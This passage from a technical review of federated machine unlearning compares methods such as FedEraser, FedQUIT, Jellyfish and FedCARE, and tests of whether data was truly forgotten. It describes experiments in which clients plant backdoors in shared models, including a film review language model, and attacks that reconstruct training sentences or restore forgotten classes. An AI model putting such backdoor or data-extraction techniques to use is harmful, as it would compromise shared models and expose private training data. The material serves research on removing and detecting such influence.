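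| Further training without the attacker, no subtraction | 99.2% / 77.2% | 84.2% / 94.3% | 99.7% / 86.5% | 92.2% / 100% |
| Old model distilled into a new network | 98.7% / 0.5% | 78.6% / 1.7% | 98.3% / 7.5% | 88.1% / 12.3% |

Some of the retrained models' rates are above zero because ordinary mistakes sometimes match the attacker's chosen label. Subtraction followed by distillation comes very close to retraining on both measures, while further training without the attacker leaves most of the backdoor in place. Subtraction did little harm to the film review model, perhaps because the clients had only fine-tuned a pretrained language model. This would fit the finding by Thudi and colleagues that subtraction works best when training has changed the weights little.

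### Whether the old model can pass back what was removed

The teacher in this method has learned from the departing client's data, so it could teach the student what the subtraction removed. Wu and colleagues argue that this does not happen with a backdoor, because the teacher behaves normally unless an input contains the trigger, and the distillation data do not contain it. When they added triggered images to the distillation data for MNIST, the backdoor did not return as long as those images made up less than 10% of the data.

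They also conclude that a client's private information will not pass to the student if the server avoids using that client's data. The backdoor experiments do not support this, because an attacker designs a backdoor to have no effect on normal inputs, whereas ordinary knowledge affects many of the model's answers. If the departing hospital was the only one with cases of a rare disease, the student could still learn something about that disease from the old model's answers about other patients' scans, much as the student in Hinton and colleagues' experiment learned about the digit 3.

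Distillation can remove a backdoor even without subtraction. In one of Wu and colleagues' tests on MNIST, four attackers planted separate backdoors, each with its own trigger and target digit. Subtracting one attacker's updates left the other three backdoors working, but they largely stopped working after distillation. When the server subtracted nothing, the backdoors were also mostly gone after distillation. A low attack success rate after distillation therefore does not show that the subtraction worked.

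The rates measured just after subtraction are better evidence, but only where the model still works. The traffic sign model classified just 11% of test images correctly at that stage, so a failed backdoor is weak evidence of unlearning. The results for digits and film reviews are more convincing because those models remained accurate.

When four attackers instead each planted part of a shared trigger, unlearning one attacker did not disable the combined trigger, even after distillation. The server had to unlearn at least two.

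### FedRecovery: hiding the remaining error with noise

*FedRecovery* (2023) removes a client's influence without further training. The server subtracts a weighted sum of "gradient residuals", which measure how much the departing client contributed in each round, and then adds Gaussian noise to the weights. The method aims to make the unlearned model statistically indistinguishable from a retrained one, a goal similar to that of the certified unlearning of Basaran and colleagues. Unlike theirs, its guarantee does not assume a convex loss, so it can apply to ordinary neural networks.

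However, to choose the right amount of noise, the server has to know how far apart the two models could be. It cannot measure this distance without retraining, so it needs a theoretical upper limit. With Basaran and colleagues' noise formula and the same ε and δ as in the earlier example, the combined noise across ResNet-18's 11.2 million weights would be about 16,000 times as large as the distance it is meant to hide. The model therefore remains useful only if the limit is very small.

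The abstract of *FedRecovery* reports that the unlearned models performed similarly to retrained ones on real datasets. In a review of the paper, the blogger thepawgrammer (2025) lists accuracy loss from the noise and limited testing on large networks as open problems.

### KNOT: retraining one group of clients

KNOT, the system Su and Li present in *Asynchronous Federated Unlearning*, limits in advance how far a client's influence can spread. It divides the clients into clusters and averages updates only within each cluster. When a client asks to be forgotten, only its cluster has to retrain, while the others continue training. This resembles SISA, with clusters of clients in place of shards of data.

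According to the documentation of Plato, a software framework that includes KNOT, the server measures how long each client takes to train and how similar the clients are, then uses an optimisation program to assign them to clusters. After an unlearning request, the affected cluster retrains until its model stops improving, and the server recombines the clusters into a global model. Ng and colleagues report that KNOT retrains up to 85% faster than competing methods, but note that coordinating the clusters adds overhead.

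With 100 clients in ten equal clusters, one request requires retraining nine clients instead of 99. Ten requests from random clients would affect about two-thirds of the clusters, so much of this benefit would disappear. Smaller clusters would limit retraining further, but each would have less data to learn from. *Guaranteeing Data Privacy in Federated Unlearning with Dynamic User Participation* (2024) finds the same trade-off in another clustered system, where larger clusters learn faster and tend to be more accurate, but more users have to retrain.

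### Clients with different data

Differences between clients should make stored updates less useful, as they do in the two-client example. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* (2023) warns that methods the server runs alone may work less well when clients differ, because the remaining clients cannot correct the result. Ng and colleagues add in their 2026 survey that removing a client with rare data can disproportionately harm the global model.

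There is little direct evidence on how large these effects are. Liu and colleagues varied the number of clients, the saving interval and the amount of local training, but not how much the clients' data differed. Wu and colleagues tested this in their later paper by dividing MNIST unevenly among clients. Distillation restored the model's accuracy at every level of unevenness they tried, and the backdoor worked less than 0.2% of the time. But MNIST is an easy dataset, and a backdoor test cannot show whether the model has forgotten a client's unusual but genuine data.

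*CULypso* (2026), a system for networks of vehicles, still reuses old updates without correcting them. The server subtracts the departing vehicle's updates from its cluster's stored averages, reweights the rest of that cluster, and replays the training with the other clusters' averages unchanged. In the two-client example, this would give −8 after ten rounds instead of 4, the same result as using A's uncorrected updates.

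### Storage

The table compares the ten hospitals from the previous section, which train a 45 MB model for 100 rounds, with phones that train a hypothetical model of one billion weights (2 GB at two bytes per weight). The phone figures assume the same number of phones and rounds as in the Gboard project.

| What the server stores | Ten hospitals, 45 MB model | Phones, 2 GB model |
|---|---|---|
| Every client update | 45 GB | 39,000 TB |
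| Client updates from every second round (FedEraser) | 22.5 GB | 19,500 TB |
| One running total per client (Wu and colleagues) | 0.45 GB | 17,000 TB |
| One combined update per round | 4.5 GB | 6 TB |

Wu and colleagues' method needs only the total of each client's updates, as their later paper points out. Storing that total instead of every update reduces storage by 99% for hospitals that take part in all 100 rounds, but by much less for phones, which contribute only about 2.3 times each. Storing one combined update per round takes little space at any scale, but then the server can subtract only whole rounds.

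FedEraser could use far less storage than it does. After the first round, its correction formula uses only the length of each stored update, so the server could save a single number in place of each later update. For the ten hospitals, this would reduce the history to the first round's 450 MB plus a few kilobytes. *A Survey on Federated Unlearning* describes other methods that store only the most important updates or compress them.

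### Privacy

Stored client updates can reveal the data that federated learning is meant to protect. *Stealing Exact Training Data from Other Clients during Federated Learning* (2026) describes an attack on a small language model that recovers training sentences from the clients' averaged update. With four clients and 32 sentences each, it recovered 101 of the 128 sentences word for word. The clients had taken only one training step, and the attack failed when the server used a different rule to apply the average. Still, separately stored updates would be easier to attack than an average, and a single break-in at the server could expose every saved round.

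Unlearning can create further leaks. *Verifiably Forgotten?* (2025) shows that an attacker can reconstruct data from differences between gradients, and *Model Inversion Attack against Federated Unlearning* (2025) describes how to reconstruct the forgotten data after unlearning. If a stored update reveals personal data, the server also has to delete the departing client's updates once it no longer needs them.

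FedEraser, FedRecovery and Wu and colleagues' method all require the server to know which client sent each update, so they conflict with secure aggregation. In *Federated Unlearning Made Practical* (2025), Mora, Mazzocca and colleagues consider it impractical to assume that real systems store client histories.

A participant other than the server can store the history of client updates. In *CULypso*, the vehicle at the head of each cluster stores its members' updates, and the server has only the cluster averages. But when a vehicle asks to be forgotten, the head sends that vehicle's complete history to the server, which then has the individual updates that the system had kept from it.

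Clients could also store their own updates. Thepawgrammer suggests that a departing client could multiply its past updates by −1 and send them in encrypted form, so that they cancel its contribution without the server seeing them. With a 45 MB model, storing the updates from 2.3 rounds of participation would take only about 100 MB on a phone. This method would be as inaccurate as any other plain subtraction, although the server could repair the model by distillation. The server also couldn't check what it was adding, so a malicious client could damage the model with a false unlearning request.

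## Federated methods that store no client updates

A server that has kept no client updates cannot unlearn by subtracting them, but the clients may still have the data needed for unlearning. In most of the methods below, the client changes the model on its own device before it leaves. Others use generated examples in place of real ones, or have the server change the model using gradients or statistics from the clients.

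### Reversing the training on the client's device

Training lowers a client's loss on its own data, so Halimi and colleagues have the departing client raise it again. The usual loss has no upper limit, and a client that kept raising it would end up with a model no better than a random one. The method therefore limits how far the weights can move:

1. The departing client works out the average of the other clients' latest models, which serves as a reference. With N equally large clients, this is (Nw − wᵢ)/(N − 1), where w is the global model and wᵢ is the client's own model from the last round.
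2. Starting from the reference, the client trains to increase the loss on its data. Whenever a step takes the weights further than a distance δ from the reference, the client moves them back to the nearest permitted point.
3. The server makes the result the new global model.
4. The remaining clients repair it with a few rounds of ordinary training.

In the two-client example, client A's only data point is 4, client B's is 10, and after 20 rounds the shared weight is 7. In the last round, A's copy moved to 5.5 and B's to 8.5. If B leaves, its reference is 2 × 7 − 8.5 = 5.5, which equals A's copy. Raising B's loss pushes the weight away from 10, so the weight falls until it is a distance δ below the reference. A δ of 1.5 would give 4, the retrained value, while a δ of 3 would give 2.5. B cannot know which δ is right, but each repair round with A alone halves the remaining error. Halimi and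 colleagues set δ to a third of the average distance between the reference and a random network.

The server stores no client updates, but the client must have taken part in the last round and kept its own model from that round. A hospital can do this easily, but a phone that last took part weeks ago can't calculate the reference because its saved model is no longer part of the latest average. The method was designed for a small number of institutions, and it removes only whole clients.

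With five clients, one of which planted a backdoor, the unlearned MNIST model reached 98.13% accuracy on clean images after 167 MB of communication, 2.7 times less than the 453 MB for retraining. The backdoor worked about as rarely as in the retrained models. A second test mirrored the departing client's images instead of using a backdoor, and unlearning on MNIST took 1.8 times less communication than retraining. Both reductions are below the paper's headline figure of 5 to 24 times.

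### FedQUIT's virtual teacher

Like SCRUB, the method of Halimi and colleagues gives the model no definite target. *FedQUIT* provides one, without an incompetent teacher or any retain-set examples. The target comes from a **virtual teacher**, which is the current global model with one of its scores changed:

1. The departing client downloads the global model and makes a copy, the student.
2. For each forget-set example, the client records the global model's raw scores for all the classes.
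3. The client replaces the correct class's score with the lowest score of any class, and converts the new scores into probabilities.
4. The client trains the student for one epoch to match these probabilities.
5. The server makes the student the new global model. The departing client can now leave, and the others resume ordinary training.

This resembles Zhang and colleagues' post-filtering, but the client leaves the other scores unchanged. With the scores from that example, the target for a picture of a 7 would be:

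| Class | Original score | Original probability | Altered score | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (correct) | 6 | 86.5% | 0 | 1.6% |
| 1 | 4 | 11.7% | 4 | 85.3% |
| 9 | 2 | 1.6% | 2 | 11.5% |
| 4 | 0 | 0.2% | 0 | 1.6% |

The target still makes a 1 about seven times as likely as a 9. The model learned these proportions from all the clients, so keeping them protects some of what the other clients contributed. An incompetent teacher's outputs would overwrite the proportions, and Chundawat and colleagues needed retain-set examples to limit the damage. The virtual teacher doesn't need a separate network or other clients' data. *FedQUIT* also tested a teacher that gave every class the same probability, and the student lost more accuracy on the retain set than with the virtual teacher.

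The paper also proves a limit on how far the weights can move:

‖w′ − w‖ ≤ √2 · ηGT

Here η is the step size, T is the number of steps and G is an upper bound on how strongly the weights affect the scores. The same limit would apply if the client raised the ordinary loss with the same η and T, so it does not explain why the virtual teacher does less damage, and its better target is a more likely reason.

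That target still differs from what a retrained model would produce, because other clients also have 7s and a retrained model would recognise most of the departing client's 7s. The method relies on the repair rounds to correct this. In a test with 80 clients that learned to predict the next character in Shakespeare, accuracy on the departing client's text fell from 66.4% to 49.1% after the local step and rose to 57.9% after the repair, compared with 58.6% for the retrained model.

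The researchers also compared their method with FedEraser and Halimi and colleagues' method. The table shows accuracy on the departed client's data after the repair, with ten clients. The figures in brackets show how many times more communication retraining used than each method.

| Data | Before | Retrained | FedEraser | Halimi and colleagues | FedQUIT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, similar across clients | 79.8% | 58.0% | 59.5% (1) | 72.8% (16) | 59.4% (20) |
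| CIFAR-100, different across clients | 62.9% | 33.5% | 35.7% (1) | 37.4% (28) | 34.6% (53) |
| CIFAR-10, different across clients | 88.6% | 81.1% | – | 84.3% (17) | 81.7% (51) |
| Bird photographs, different across clients | 84.5% | 34.4% | – | 39.8% (4) | 38.0% (5) |

FedQUIT came close to retraining on this measure even when the clients had similar data, a case in which the method of Halimi and colleagues left much of the advantage in place. In the first test, however, a membership attack scored 60.6% against FedQUIT, compared with 55.6% against the retrained model.

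On CIFAR-100, a model unlearned with Halimi and colleagues' method had 1% test accuracy just after the local step, the same as guessing. But it recovered with a sixteenth of the communication that retraining needed, so its weights must have kept much of what it had learned. Lee and colleagues found the same in language models, which quickly relearned what they had apparently forgotten. With FedQUIT, test accuracy fell from 59.9% to 25.5% when clients had similar data, and from 53.8% to 45.2% when their data differed.

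In these tests, the repair stopped once the model matched the retrained model's test accuracy. A real server has no retrained model to compare with, so it might continue the repair longer. When the researchers allowed half as much communication as retraining, accuracy on the departed client's data rose to 62.6% in the first CIFAR-100 test, but test accuracy also rose, from 58.7% to 61.7%. Most of the increase may therefore be general improvement rather than a return of what the model had forgotten.

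A client can use the same procedure to forget only some of its examples. In one test, each client removed 1% of its data, or about 50 images, from the classes for which it had the fewest images. Accuracy on the removed images fell from 66.7% to 56.7%. Retraining gave 55.0%, a difference of less than one image per client.

Several clients can also leave at once. Each trains its own student and the server averages them, but each student has forgotten only its own client's data. When two of ten clients left, the result was still close to retraining. If many more left at once, averaging would dilute each client's change. The clients could instead take turns, which would require an extra round for each.

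The departing client has only the model and the forget set, so the impossibility result for forget-only unlearning applies to its step. The remaining clients then train on the retain set, which can supply the missing information. This repair training therefore matters for more than accuracy, and both methods need the remaining clients to stay available.

### Generating labels with untrained teachers

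*Class-wise Federated Unlearning* also works on the client's device, but returns to teachers that have learned nothing. The paper describes overwriting old memories with new ones. In practice, the teachers generate only labels, which the client attaches to its real images:

1. The client creates ten untrained networks and averages their outputs for each image to forget.
2. The client lowers the correct class's share and rescales the rest. If the average is 0.30 for cat, 0.36 for dog and 0.34 for horse, halving the share for cat gives 0.18, 0.42 and 0.40.
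3. The client trains the model to give these answers.
4. The server averages the client's model with those of the other clients.

In step 3, the client minimises:

L(new labels) − L(old labels) + (λ/2) ‖J(θ − θ*)‖²

The last term penalizes changes to weights that matter for the client's data. θ* is the weights before unlearning, J is a compressed table of how each weight affects the loss on the client's examples, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Average test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.4% with this term, 28% without it, and 81.0% for retraining.

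*Class-wise Federated Unlearning* tested the method with four clients, one of which had to forget one class of its own images. This is narrower than class unlearning as defined earlier, because the other clients keep their examples of the class. That client had planted a backdoor in the images to be forgotten. Averaged over the ten CIFAR-10 classes, the backdoor worked 74% of the time before unlearning and 1.6% afterwards, compared with 0.5% after retraining. Unlearning took 9 seconds, while retraining took 891.

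The method is less suited to a client that wants all its data forgotten. The penalty comes from the client's own examples, so it would protect the knowledge the client wants to remove, and there would be no local retain set that needs protecting. Averaging also dilutes the forgetting, which the paper acknowledges may slow forgetting as the number of clients grows. The paper also acknowledges that the method cannot work if the client no longer has the images.

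### Sending noise instead of the data to forget

*Jellyfish* moves most of the work to the server and gives it artificial images in place of the forget set:

1. The departing client starts with random pixels and adjusts them until the global model confidently assigns them to the class to forget. It sends these images to the server.
2. The server finds which channels in the network's last convolutional layer respond most weakly to the images, and trains the model to suppress them. This is meant to separate the class from the others.
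3. The server trains the model to stop giving the images their original label. It steers the answers partly towards each image's second most likely class and partly towards an incompetent teacher's outputs, and penalises large changes to the weights.
4. If accuracy falls too far, the remaining clients make similar images for the classes to keep, and the server trains the model on those.

The penalty in step 3 could also preserve what the model should forget, so the server turns it off for the weights that most affect the class being forgotten. Without this precaution, the model still recognised 81% of that class.

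The client barely uses its real images to make the noise. It minimises −log M(x)ᵧ, where M(x)ᵧ is the probability that the model gives to label y for the noise image x. This depends only on the model and the label. If two hospitals have scans labelled "pneumonia", noise from either one represents the whole class, so the server cannot use it to remove one hospital's scans and keep the other's. *Jellyfish* can therefore handle only requests to remove a whole class, the only kind it tests. A server that knows the class names could make all the noise itself, with no clients online.

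The table shows accuracy on the retained classes, then on the forgotten ones.

| Classes to forget | Before | Retrained | Jellyfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 90.1% / 94.6% | 91.7% / 0% | 87.2% / 0% |
| 2 of 10 (CIFAR-10) | 90.1% / 93.6% | 90.1% / 0% | 87.4% / 0.2% |
| 1 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 64.4% / 84.0% | 80.7% / 0% | 78.5% / 1.0% |
| 20 of 100 (CIFAR-100) | 64.4% / 63.6% | 78.1% / 0% | 58.8% / 1.3% |

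On CIFAR-10, Jellyfish loses a few percentage points of accuracy. The CIFAR-100 results are harder to interpret. Removing one class in a hundred should barely affect the other 99, yet accuracy on them was 16 points higher after retraining than before. The original model may have had too little training. When 20 classes were removed, Jellyfish's accuracy was 19 points lower than that of retraining.

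In the one case reported, unlearning lowered a client's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93.9% to 85.4%, and repairing the model by training on noise raised it to 91.9%, close to the retrained model's 92.3%.

### Using generated images to limit the damage

Generated images can also replace the retain set, while the client uses its real data for the forgetting. In *FedCARE* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2026), the server trains a generator that turns random numbers and a class label into images that the global model assigns to that class. The server trains the generator once and sends it to any client that asks for unlearning.

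The client then raises the loss on its forget set, but first checks each step against the generated images. If g is the direction that raises the forget-set loss fastest and r is the direction that raises the loss on the generated images fastest, the client moves in the direction:

d = g − max(0, g · r) r / ‖r‖²

Suppose the model has two weights, with g = (2, 1) and r = (1, 0). Moving along g would also damage the model's answers on the generated images, because g · r = 2 is positive. The client removes the part of g that lies along r, (2, 0), and moves along (0, 1). If g · r were negative, the client would use g unchanged.

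To forget a few examples, the client uses only those as the forget set. To forget a whole class, one client with many examples of it does the unlearning, the generator leaves that class out, and the other clients delete their examples of it before the repair. FedCARE is the only method here whose researchers tested it on all three kinds of request. The table gives their results for ten clients with different CIFAR-10 data, with retraining first and FedCARE second.

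| Request | Accuracy on unaffected classes | Accuracy on affected classes | Membership attack | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One client | 81.6% / 81.3% | 78.6% / 78.5% | 50.3% / 50.4% | 7,892 s / 125 s |
| 10% of one client's examples | 82.5% / 82.2% | 80.8% / 80.5% | 50.7% / 51.4% | 8,696 s / 138 s |
| One class | 84.0% / 83.9% | 0% / 0% | – | 8,587 s / 301 s |

These results are very close to those of retraining, but the accuracies in the first two rows are weak evidence of forgetting. "Affected classes" are those that contain some of the forgotten data, and other clients have examples of them too. The membership attack is more relevant, as is a backdoor test in which the backdoor stopped working entirely.

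Li and colleagues also found that repair training can bring back what a model has forgotten. After ordinary repair training, a backdoor worked 46% of the time, even though the client that planted it had left. In their method, therefore, the remaining clients change only the network's final classifying layer, and the server removes any part of their combined update that points back towards the old model. With both restrictions, the backdoor never worked. The methods of Halimi and colleagues and FedQUIT use ordinary repair training, so they may also bring back what the model has forgotten.

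However, the restrictions can prevent necessary corrections. If the local step goes too far, the model should move back towards the old one. In the two-client example, the old weight was 7 and the retrained weight is 4, but B might overshoot to 2.5. The repair would then have to raise the weight, which the server's filter would block. Freezing the earlier layers also preserves any trace of the departed client that the local step failed to remove from them.

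The generator may also retain information about the departing client, because it was trained using a model that had learned from that client's data. Li and colleagues propose reusing the generator for later requests. If one hospital had supplied all the cases of a rare disease, the generator might keep producing images based on them after the hospital left. Training a new generator after each request would avoid this but take extra time.

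### Changing the model on the server

Two methods let the server do the unlearning without real or generated examples, though it still needs information from the clients.

FOUL (federated on-server unlearning), by Nguyen and colleagues, requires training from the start with a network that splits into two parts after some shared early layers. One part learns features that are the same for every client, such as the shape of a dog, and the other learns what varies, such as whether the dog appears in a photograph or a sketch. To separate them, each client trains the first part to give similar outputs for all examples of a class, and the second to give varied ones. The classifier uses only the first part, but a decoder must reconstruct the image from both.

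When clients leave, the server freezes the shared features and changes only the second part. It combines the clients' gradients into a step that agrees with the remaining clients' gradients and conflicts with the departing clients' gradients. The server therefore needs gradients from both groups and has to know which group each came from. If only one client is leaving, secure aggregation within each group would not hide its gradient, because its group has no other gradients to add to it.

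Nguyen and colleagues report that FOUL outperforms retraining, and propose measuring how quickly a model reaches its best level of forgetting. Faster forgetting is an advantage, but a model that forgets more than the retrained one has forgotten too much. The design also assumes that a departing client's contribution to the shared features can stay. That may be acceptable for general features, such as the shape of a dog. But if the model learned to recognise a rare disease from one hospital's data, that knowledge would stay in the frozen part, and a retrained model would not have it.

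*ToFU*, by Tran and colleagues, also changes training to make later forgetting easier. Neither method can help with a model that a federation has already trained in the ordinary way.

*Tackling Federated Unlearning as a Parameter Estimation Problem* needs no special training. After training, clients measure the curvature of the loss on their data with respect to each weight and send the server one number per weight (the diagonal of the Hessian). The server uses these numbers to estimate how much an attacker could learn from each weight about whether the forget set was in the training data. It resets the weights that reveal the most, and the clients then briefly retrain the model without the forget set.

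Under the paper's assumptions, if each weight is treated separately, its score works out as:

score = ½ · (share of the weight's curvature that comes from the forget set)²

If the forget set accounts for 90% of one weight's curvature and 10% of another's, their scores are 0.405 and 0.005, so the server would reset the first weight and keep the second.

This score leaves out how far the forget set moved the weight. In the one-weight examples, every data point has the same curvature, so the score would be the same for forgetting a 10 as for a 1,000. The paper derives the score by assuming that slightly reducing the forget set's influence would change the spread of the possible weights but not their centre.

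For ResNet-18, each client's numbers take up 45 MB, the same as a client update. The server needs the departing client's numbers separately from the rest. If it collects them only after a request, the client must still be online and have its data. If it collects them from every client in advance, the departing client can be absent, but the server has to store as much as it would for the running totals of Wu and colleagues.

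The method handles requests to remove clients and classes. The paper's abstract reports that membership attacks perform close to guessing, but that accuracy normalised against retrained models is only about 0.8. Resetting weights therefore seems to do more lasting damage than the best on-device methods, although the experiments are not directly comparable.

### What each method needs

No method in the table needs a stored history of client updates, but most need the departing client to take part one last time. The exceptions are Jellyfish, which needs only a class name, and the parameter-estimation method, if the server has collected the statistics in advance.

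| Method | Special training in advance | Needed from the departing client | Needed from the remaining clients | Requests tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halimi and colleagues | No | Forget set, its model from the last round | A few rounds of training | Clients |
| FedQUIT | No | Forget set, for one round | Repair rounds | Clients, samples |
| *Class-wise Federated Unlearning* | No | Forget set and the rest of its data | Their models, for averaging | One class of one client's data |
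| Jellyfish | No | Noise images for the class | Noise images, if the model needs repair | Whole classes |
| Li and colleagues | No, but the server trains a generator | Forget set | Training of the last layer | Clients, samples, classes |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Yes | Gradients | Gradients | Clients |
| Parameter estimation | No | Curvature, one number per weight | Curvature, then a short retraining | Clients, classes |

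## Tests of whether the data has been forgotten

Most of the evidence for these methods so far comes from accuracy on the forget set, membership inference attacks and planted backdoors. These tests don't measure what remains in the weights, and low accuracy is the weakest evidence of forgetting. A classifier gives every class a score and picks the highest, so a developer could make it "forget" horses by subtracting 1,000 from the score for "horse". Accuracy on horses would fall to zero, but the network would still contain everything it had learned about them, and anyone with the weights could add the 1,000 back.

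### Restoring a forgotten class without any data

In *Source-Free Class Relearning*, Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri test whether real unlearning methods leave a class in the network in this way. Most of an image network's layers turn an image into a list of numbers, called features, and the last layer turns the features into class scores. The tester has the unlearned model and the name of the forgotten class, but no images, and changes only the last layer:

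1. The tester draws random points in the space of possible features and lets the last layer classify them.
2. For each retained class, the tester keeps the points that the model assigns to it most confidently. These stand in for that class.
3. The tester also keeps the points that the model assigns least confidently and relabels them as the forgotten class.
4. The tester trains the last layer on both groups of points.

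Points with low confidence tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and real images of the forgotten class also tend to get unconfident answers. The relabelled points need not look like real features of that class. On average, their contribution to one training step raises the real images' score for the forgotten class, relative to a retained class, if:

s · f + r > 0

Here, s is the mean of the relabelled points, f is the mean of the real images' features, and r is a correction that is often small. Therefore s and f only have to point in roughly the same direction.

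The table shows ResNet-18's accuracy on test images of the forgotten class, before and after this procedure. Each figure is an average over ten classes, forgotten one at a time. TinyImageNet is a collection of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Model | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TinyImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 0% → 32.7% | 0% → 46.7% | 0% → 39.4% |
| Incompetent teacher | 1.1% → 96.2% | 0% → 97.1% | 3.4% → 44.2% |
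| Random relabelling | 12.8% → 71.6% | 2.7% → 81.9% | 0.8% → 49.6% |
| SCRUB | 0% → 33.2% | 1.0% → 75.0% | 0% → 35.8% |

The retrained model serves as the control. It never saw the class, yet with a new last layer it can recognise a third of the class's images in CIFAR-10, because the features it learned for telling deer, dogs and trucks apart also separate many horses from everything else. SCRUB's 33% on CIFAR-10 is not evidence of hidden knowledge, since the class was no easier to restore than in the control. On CIFAR-100, however, SCRUB is 28 points above the control. The incompetent teacher is more than 60 points above it on CIFAR-10 and 50 on CIFAR-100, but only 5 on TinyImageNet.

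A tester could also "restore" horses by making the model call everything a horse. To rule this out, Dehghani and colleagues combine two quantities into a relearning score:

score = 2KF / (K + F)

F is the rise in accuracy on the forgotten class, and K is 1 minus any fall in accuracy on the retained classes. For the incompetent teacher on CIFAR-10, accuracy on the retained classes fell from 92.4% to 88.2%, so K is 0.96. F is 0.95, and the resulting score is 0.95. SCRUB and the retrained model both score 0.49.

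After the incompetent-teacher method had removed horses, the model recognised none of the test horses, but a plot of their features still showed a tight cluster. A new last layer recognised 99.8% of them. Because only the last layer changed, the earlier layers must already have kept the horses apart from the other images. Another method, which raises the loss on the forget set while lowering it on the retain set, scattered the horses across several clusters, and a new last layer recognised only 11% of them. The incompetent teacher may leave a cluster because the student learns to give all horses similar answers, which it can do without mixing their features with those of other animals.

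Restoring a class does not recover the training images or show whose they were. But restoring it would still matter in a face-recognition model where each class is one person, because the model could recognise that person again.

A failed attempt does not prove that the class is gone, either. An alternative test uses five real images of the forgotten class. On TinyImageNet, where the test without data had found little, using these images raised accuracy to 86% for the incompetent teacher and 59% for SCRUB, compared with 4% for the retrained model. The test without data also becomes less reliable when a model has forgotten several classes, because the tester cannot tell which forgotten class each unconfident point should represent.

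### How long a departed client's influence lasts

Ordinary test accuracy is a poor measure of what a federated model has learned from one client. Romandini and colleagues trained a vision transformer for 100 rounds with and without one client, then measured each version's accuracy on that client's training data and on separate test data.

| Photographs | Test data, without → with the client | Client's data, without → with the client |
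|---|---|---|
| Birds, similar across clients | 69.4% → 70.7% | 68.0% → 99.5% |
| Aircraft, similar across clients | 68.5% → 68.8% | 66.0% → 90.0% |
| Birds, different across clients | 59.1% → 57.4% | 57.3% → 83.8% |
| Aircraft, different across clients | 54.6% → 58.4% | 58.8% → 88.2% |

In the first row, a server that measured only test accuracy would find a difference of about one point, while accuracy on the client's own data differs by more than 31 points. Successful unlearning should lower accuracy on the client's data from 99.5% to about 68%, which the model can reach by training on the other clients' photographs alone.

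When the researchers followed the model round by round, accuracy on the client's data jumped each time the client took part. It then drifted down if the client stayed away, but remained above test accuracy. To see what happens after a client leaves for good, they used the simulation of 500 clients described earlier and measured how far the model's answers on the departed client's data were from random:

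KL( f(x), p ), where p gives every class the same probability

Zero would mean completely random answers, but the right target is the retrained model's value, as with the ZRF score. Like the accuracy results, this measure showed that the client's influence lasted when clients had similar data and faded within a few rounds when their data were very different.

Some common measures give better scores to models that forget too much. Romandini and colleagues recommend that the unlearned model match the retrained model, but also differ as much as possible from the original on the forget set. These aims conflict whenever the retrained model still does well on the forget set. On the bird photographs, a model that got all the client's images wrong would differ most from the original, but its accuracy would be 68 points below the retrained model's.

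### Testing the examples a model memorised

An average over all of a client's data can also hide a failure to forget. Most of a client's examples resemble other clients' data, so a model would classify them correctly whether or not it had forgotten them. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Federated Unlearning via the Lens of Memorization*, argue that unlearning should remove only the information that the forget set adds to what the retain set already provides:

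I(M; R, F) − I(M; R) = I(M; F | R)

M is the model, R the retain set, F the forget set and I the mutual information. To find the examples that carry this extra information, they give each one a memorisation score:

score(x) = P(original model classifies x correctly) − average P(retrained model classifies x correctly)

If the original model always gets an unusual photograph right and retrained models get it right 20% of the time, the photograph scores 0.8. A typical photograph that both kinds of model always get right scores 0.

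Wei and colleagues then ranked a departing client's examples by this score and compared unlearned models with retrained ones on each group. The table gives accuracies for ten clients with similar data, one of which left. FedOSD is a version of gradient ascent designed to avoid conflicts with the other clients' updates. NoT flips the sign of some weights before repairing the model, and FedMemPrune is Wei and colleagues' own method.

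| Method | CIFAR-100, all the client's data | CIFAR-100, most memorised 5% | CIFAR-10, all the client's data | CIFAR-10, most memorised 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained model | 81.4% | 23.2% | 90.3% | 12.8% |
| Halimi and colleagues | 78.9% | 51.5% | 94.9% | 58.3% |
| FedRecovery | 83.2% | 60.7% | 95.6% | 73.9% |
| FedOSD | 81.2% | 54.0% | 94.5% | 66.8% |
| NoT | 79.8% | 54.8% | 91.1% | 36.4% |
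| FedMemPrune | 80.8% | 30.8% | 90.6% | 20.3% |

On CIFAR-100, FedOSD's overall score is within 0.2 points of retraining, but it is 31 points too high on the most memorised examples and about five points too low on the least memorised 80%. These errors nearly cancel in the overall score. FedOSD has forgotten ordinary examples that it should still recognise and kept many of the unusual ones. FedRecovery has the same problem on handwritten characters, with a gap of 0.1 points overall and 27 points on the most memorised examples.

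Matching the retrained model on the top group is not enough either. On the handwritten characters, NoT came within about one point of the retrained model on that group but scored 23 points below it on the next 5%, which the retrained model almost always got right.

FedMemPrune resets the weights that the remaining clients' updates change least, on the assumption that these contain more of what the model memorised from the departed client. The remaining clients then repair the model through further training. Repair training alone left large gaps on the most memorised examples, and was enough only when the departed client's data had nothing in common with the other clients' data. This fits the rapid fading that Romandini and colleagues saw with very different clients.

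These gaps need some caution because the score selects examples that retrained models tend to get wrong, which partly explains why retrained accuracy in the top group is low. That accuracy also varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about nine points on both datasets, though most of the gaps for the older methods are much larger. The test is useful for comparing methods in a laboratory, but a working federation could not use it on a real request because calculating the scores requires several retrained models.

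### Generating images of what the model still knows

Skyeye, a test in Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *Forgetting to Witness*, does not require a retrained model. The person who asked for the deletion downloads the unlearned model and uses it to train an image generator. The generator receives random numbers z and a label y, and learns to minimise:

L = −½ log D(G(z, y)) − ½ log C(G(z, y))ᵧ

G(z, y) is the generated image. C is the unlearned model, which stays fixed, and its term rewards images that C assigns to label y. D is a second network, trained alongside the generator to distinguish real images from generated ones, and its term rewards realistic images. The user then generates images of the deleted class. If they resemble the deleted data, the unlearning has failed.

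Wang and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits and on 400 photographs of 40 people's faces. Before unlearning, the generator produced recognisable images of each digit or person. Afterwards, it still did so for the retained classes but not for the removed one. The researchers judged the images by eye.

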